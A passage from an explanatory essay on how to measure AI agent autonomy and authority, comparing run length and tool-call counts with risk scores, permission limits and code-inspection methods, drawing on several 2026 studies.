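| Release code to customers | 3 calls, 2 minutes | Whether the code is ready | A live service | The old version can return, but lost orders may not | Customers, unless someone tests it first |

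The reformatting run has by far the most tool calls and the log monitor runs by far the longest, but neither can do much harm. The payment and the release have the most serious consequences and the shortest logs.

*Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (2026) proposes an index of how much an organization gets out of AI, and bases its measure of autonomy on run length. It calculates "autonomy mass", U, as a weighted sum of the steps an agent takes without user intervention and the hours it is actively running. The index then uses U in a multiplier, 1 + γ ln(1 + U), where γ sets how much autonomy counts. The logarithm keeps a 20-hour run from dominating the score.

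The scores below use a weight of 1 for both steps and hours, γ = 0.1 and no adjustment for repeated work. Each of the monitor's 96 checks is assumed to take five seconds, so the monitor is active for only 8 minutes of the night.

| Run | Steps | Active hours | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformat 400 files | 400 | 0.33 | 1.60 |
| Watch logs overnight | 96 | 0.13 | 1.46 |
| Release code | 3 | 0.03 | 1.14 |
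| Move money | 1 | under 0.001 | 1.07 |

Any positive weights would give the same order, because the runs rank the same way by steps and by active hours. The index is meant to reward sophisticated use of AI, so this ranking fits its purpose. But anyone who read the multiplier as a measure of authority would rank the four cases in almost exactly the reverse order.

Consequences alone don't measure authority either, because requests that delegate different decisions can end in the same payment call. If the user specifies the amount and the recipient, the agent only carries out the payment, but if the user writes "pay the largest invoice that looks correct", the agent decides who gets paid and how much.

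The payment agent's limit better describes its authority. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an example of a digital credential that lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The owner risks at most $50,000 whether the agent makes one trade or five hundred.

That example also shows that an agent's authority can grow without any change in what it does. Suppose the owner of the log monitor gives it permission to restart servers. On a quiet night, it still reads the same logs, makes the same 96 calls and runs for the same eight hours. The log of the run looks identical, so an analyst assessing authority has to look at the permission settings as well as the log.

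### Scores for risk and autonomy

Anthropic's February 2026 study is the largest public test of whether autonomy and risk rise together in real use. A Claude model scored each of 998,481 API calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that an error would have no consequences, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. The autonomy scale runs from following explicit human instructions to operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

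| Group of tool calls | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Health and status checks on a system, on a schedule | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Cryptocurrency trades for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Reminders to meeting participants | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Bug fixes released to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Patient records retrieved for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Reactive chemicals moved in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Two of these groups closely match the hard cases. The status checks, which resemble the overnight log monitor, have nearly the highest autonomy score and almost the lowest possible risk. The releases to live applications have a middling autonomy score and more than three times the risk. These groups come from a list of extremes, so they show that autonomy and risk don't always rise together, but not how often this happens. Across all groups, risk was mostly at the low end of the scale while autonomy varied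 widely, and few groups were high on both.

A scheduled status check probably follows a fixed routine and leaves the agent few choices. Its autonomy score of 8.0 therefore suggests that the model was responding mostly to the absence of a person, which is only part of what the researchers meant by autonomy.

Cryptocurrency trades received a low risk score even though they move money. The researchers could not tell whether the trades were real, and simulated trades carry no risk. They believe that many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security evaluations.

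About 8,000 of the calls, or 0.8%, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and 73% seemed to have a human in the loop in some way.

A model assigned each of these labels from the context of a single call. Because it tended to overestimate human involvement, the shares with safeguards and with a human in the loop are probably too high. The researchers treat the 1-to-10 scores as more useful for comparing actions than as absolute values.

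The 0.8% also depends on the unit counted. As with run length, agents that take many steps get the most weight, because the researchers sampled individual calls. Suppose 50 customers run coding agents that make 100 harmless calls each, and 50 others run agents that each send one email to a client. Irreversible actions are 50 of 5,050 calls, about 1%, but half of the customers have given an agent the power to take one.

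The case for measuring run length is that longer runs may expose people to more consequences that they have not individually approved. If each call had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a turn of 10 calls would have a 7.7% chance of including at least one irreversible action, and a turn of 100 calls would have a 55% chance. Feng and colleagues also warn that simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes.

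But the chance of an irreversible action depends on the agent's permissions and task. The agent that reformats an isolated copy can't email a customer however long it runs, while an agent whose only job is to send payments takes an irreversible action on its first call. Longer runs increase exposure only where the agent's permissions allow serious consequences.

### Reasons to keep the counts

Tool calls and minutes remain useful despite this, partly because they are very easy to collect. Harnesses already log the events, and an analyst can count them without reading anyone's prompts or code. By contrast, working out who made each decision requires a model to read whole transcripts.

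The counts are also reproducible. Two analysts who apply the same rules to the same log get the same number, even if they interpret it differently, but they could easily disagree about whether a tool call deserves a risk score of 2 or 4.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website, proposes scoring the code that runs an agent, without running the agent. This method examines authority more directly than run counts do. Such a score could show that the log monitor had gained permission to restart servers, if the permission appears in the code. Feng and colleagues consider code inspection a reasonable preliminary step, but object that it can't capture how users and agents interact. Run counts capture some of that interaction, so the two methods complement each other.

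Counts are most useful for following one product over time. If 0.8% of an agent's calls are irreversible and its average turn grows from 8 calls to 16, the expected number of irreversible actions rises from 64 to 128 per 1,000 human messages. The call count alone is enough to detect this increase as long as the 0.8% rate stays the same.

The share changes if the vendor changes the agent's tools or permissions. Requiring approval for outgoing email reduces the agent's authority even if its runs double in length, and adding a payment tool increases its authority even if its runs get shorter. Readers could tell these cases apart if the vendor published a dated list of permission changes next to the curve.

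The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues seem to care more about such limits than about run length. When asked what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, most wanted reliable work, and more than half of the responses also called for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. A developer may reasonably let an agent run for hours if it works on an isolated copy, keeps a readable log and makes changes that can be undone. The length of that run would partly reflect how little damage the agent could do.
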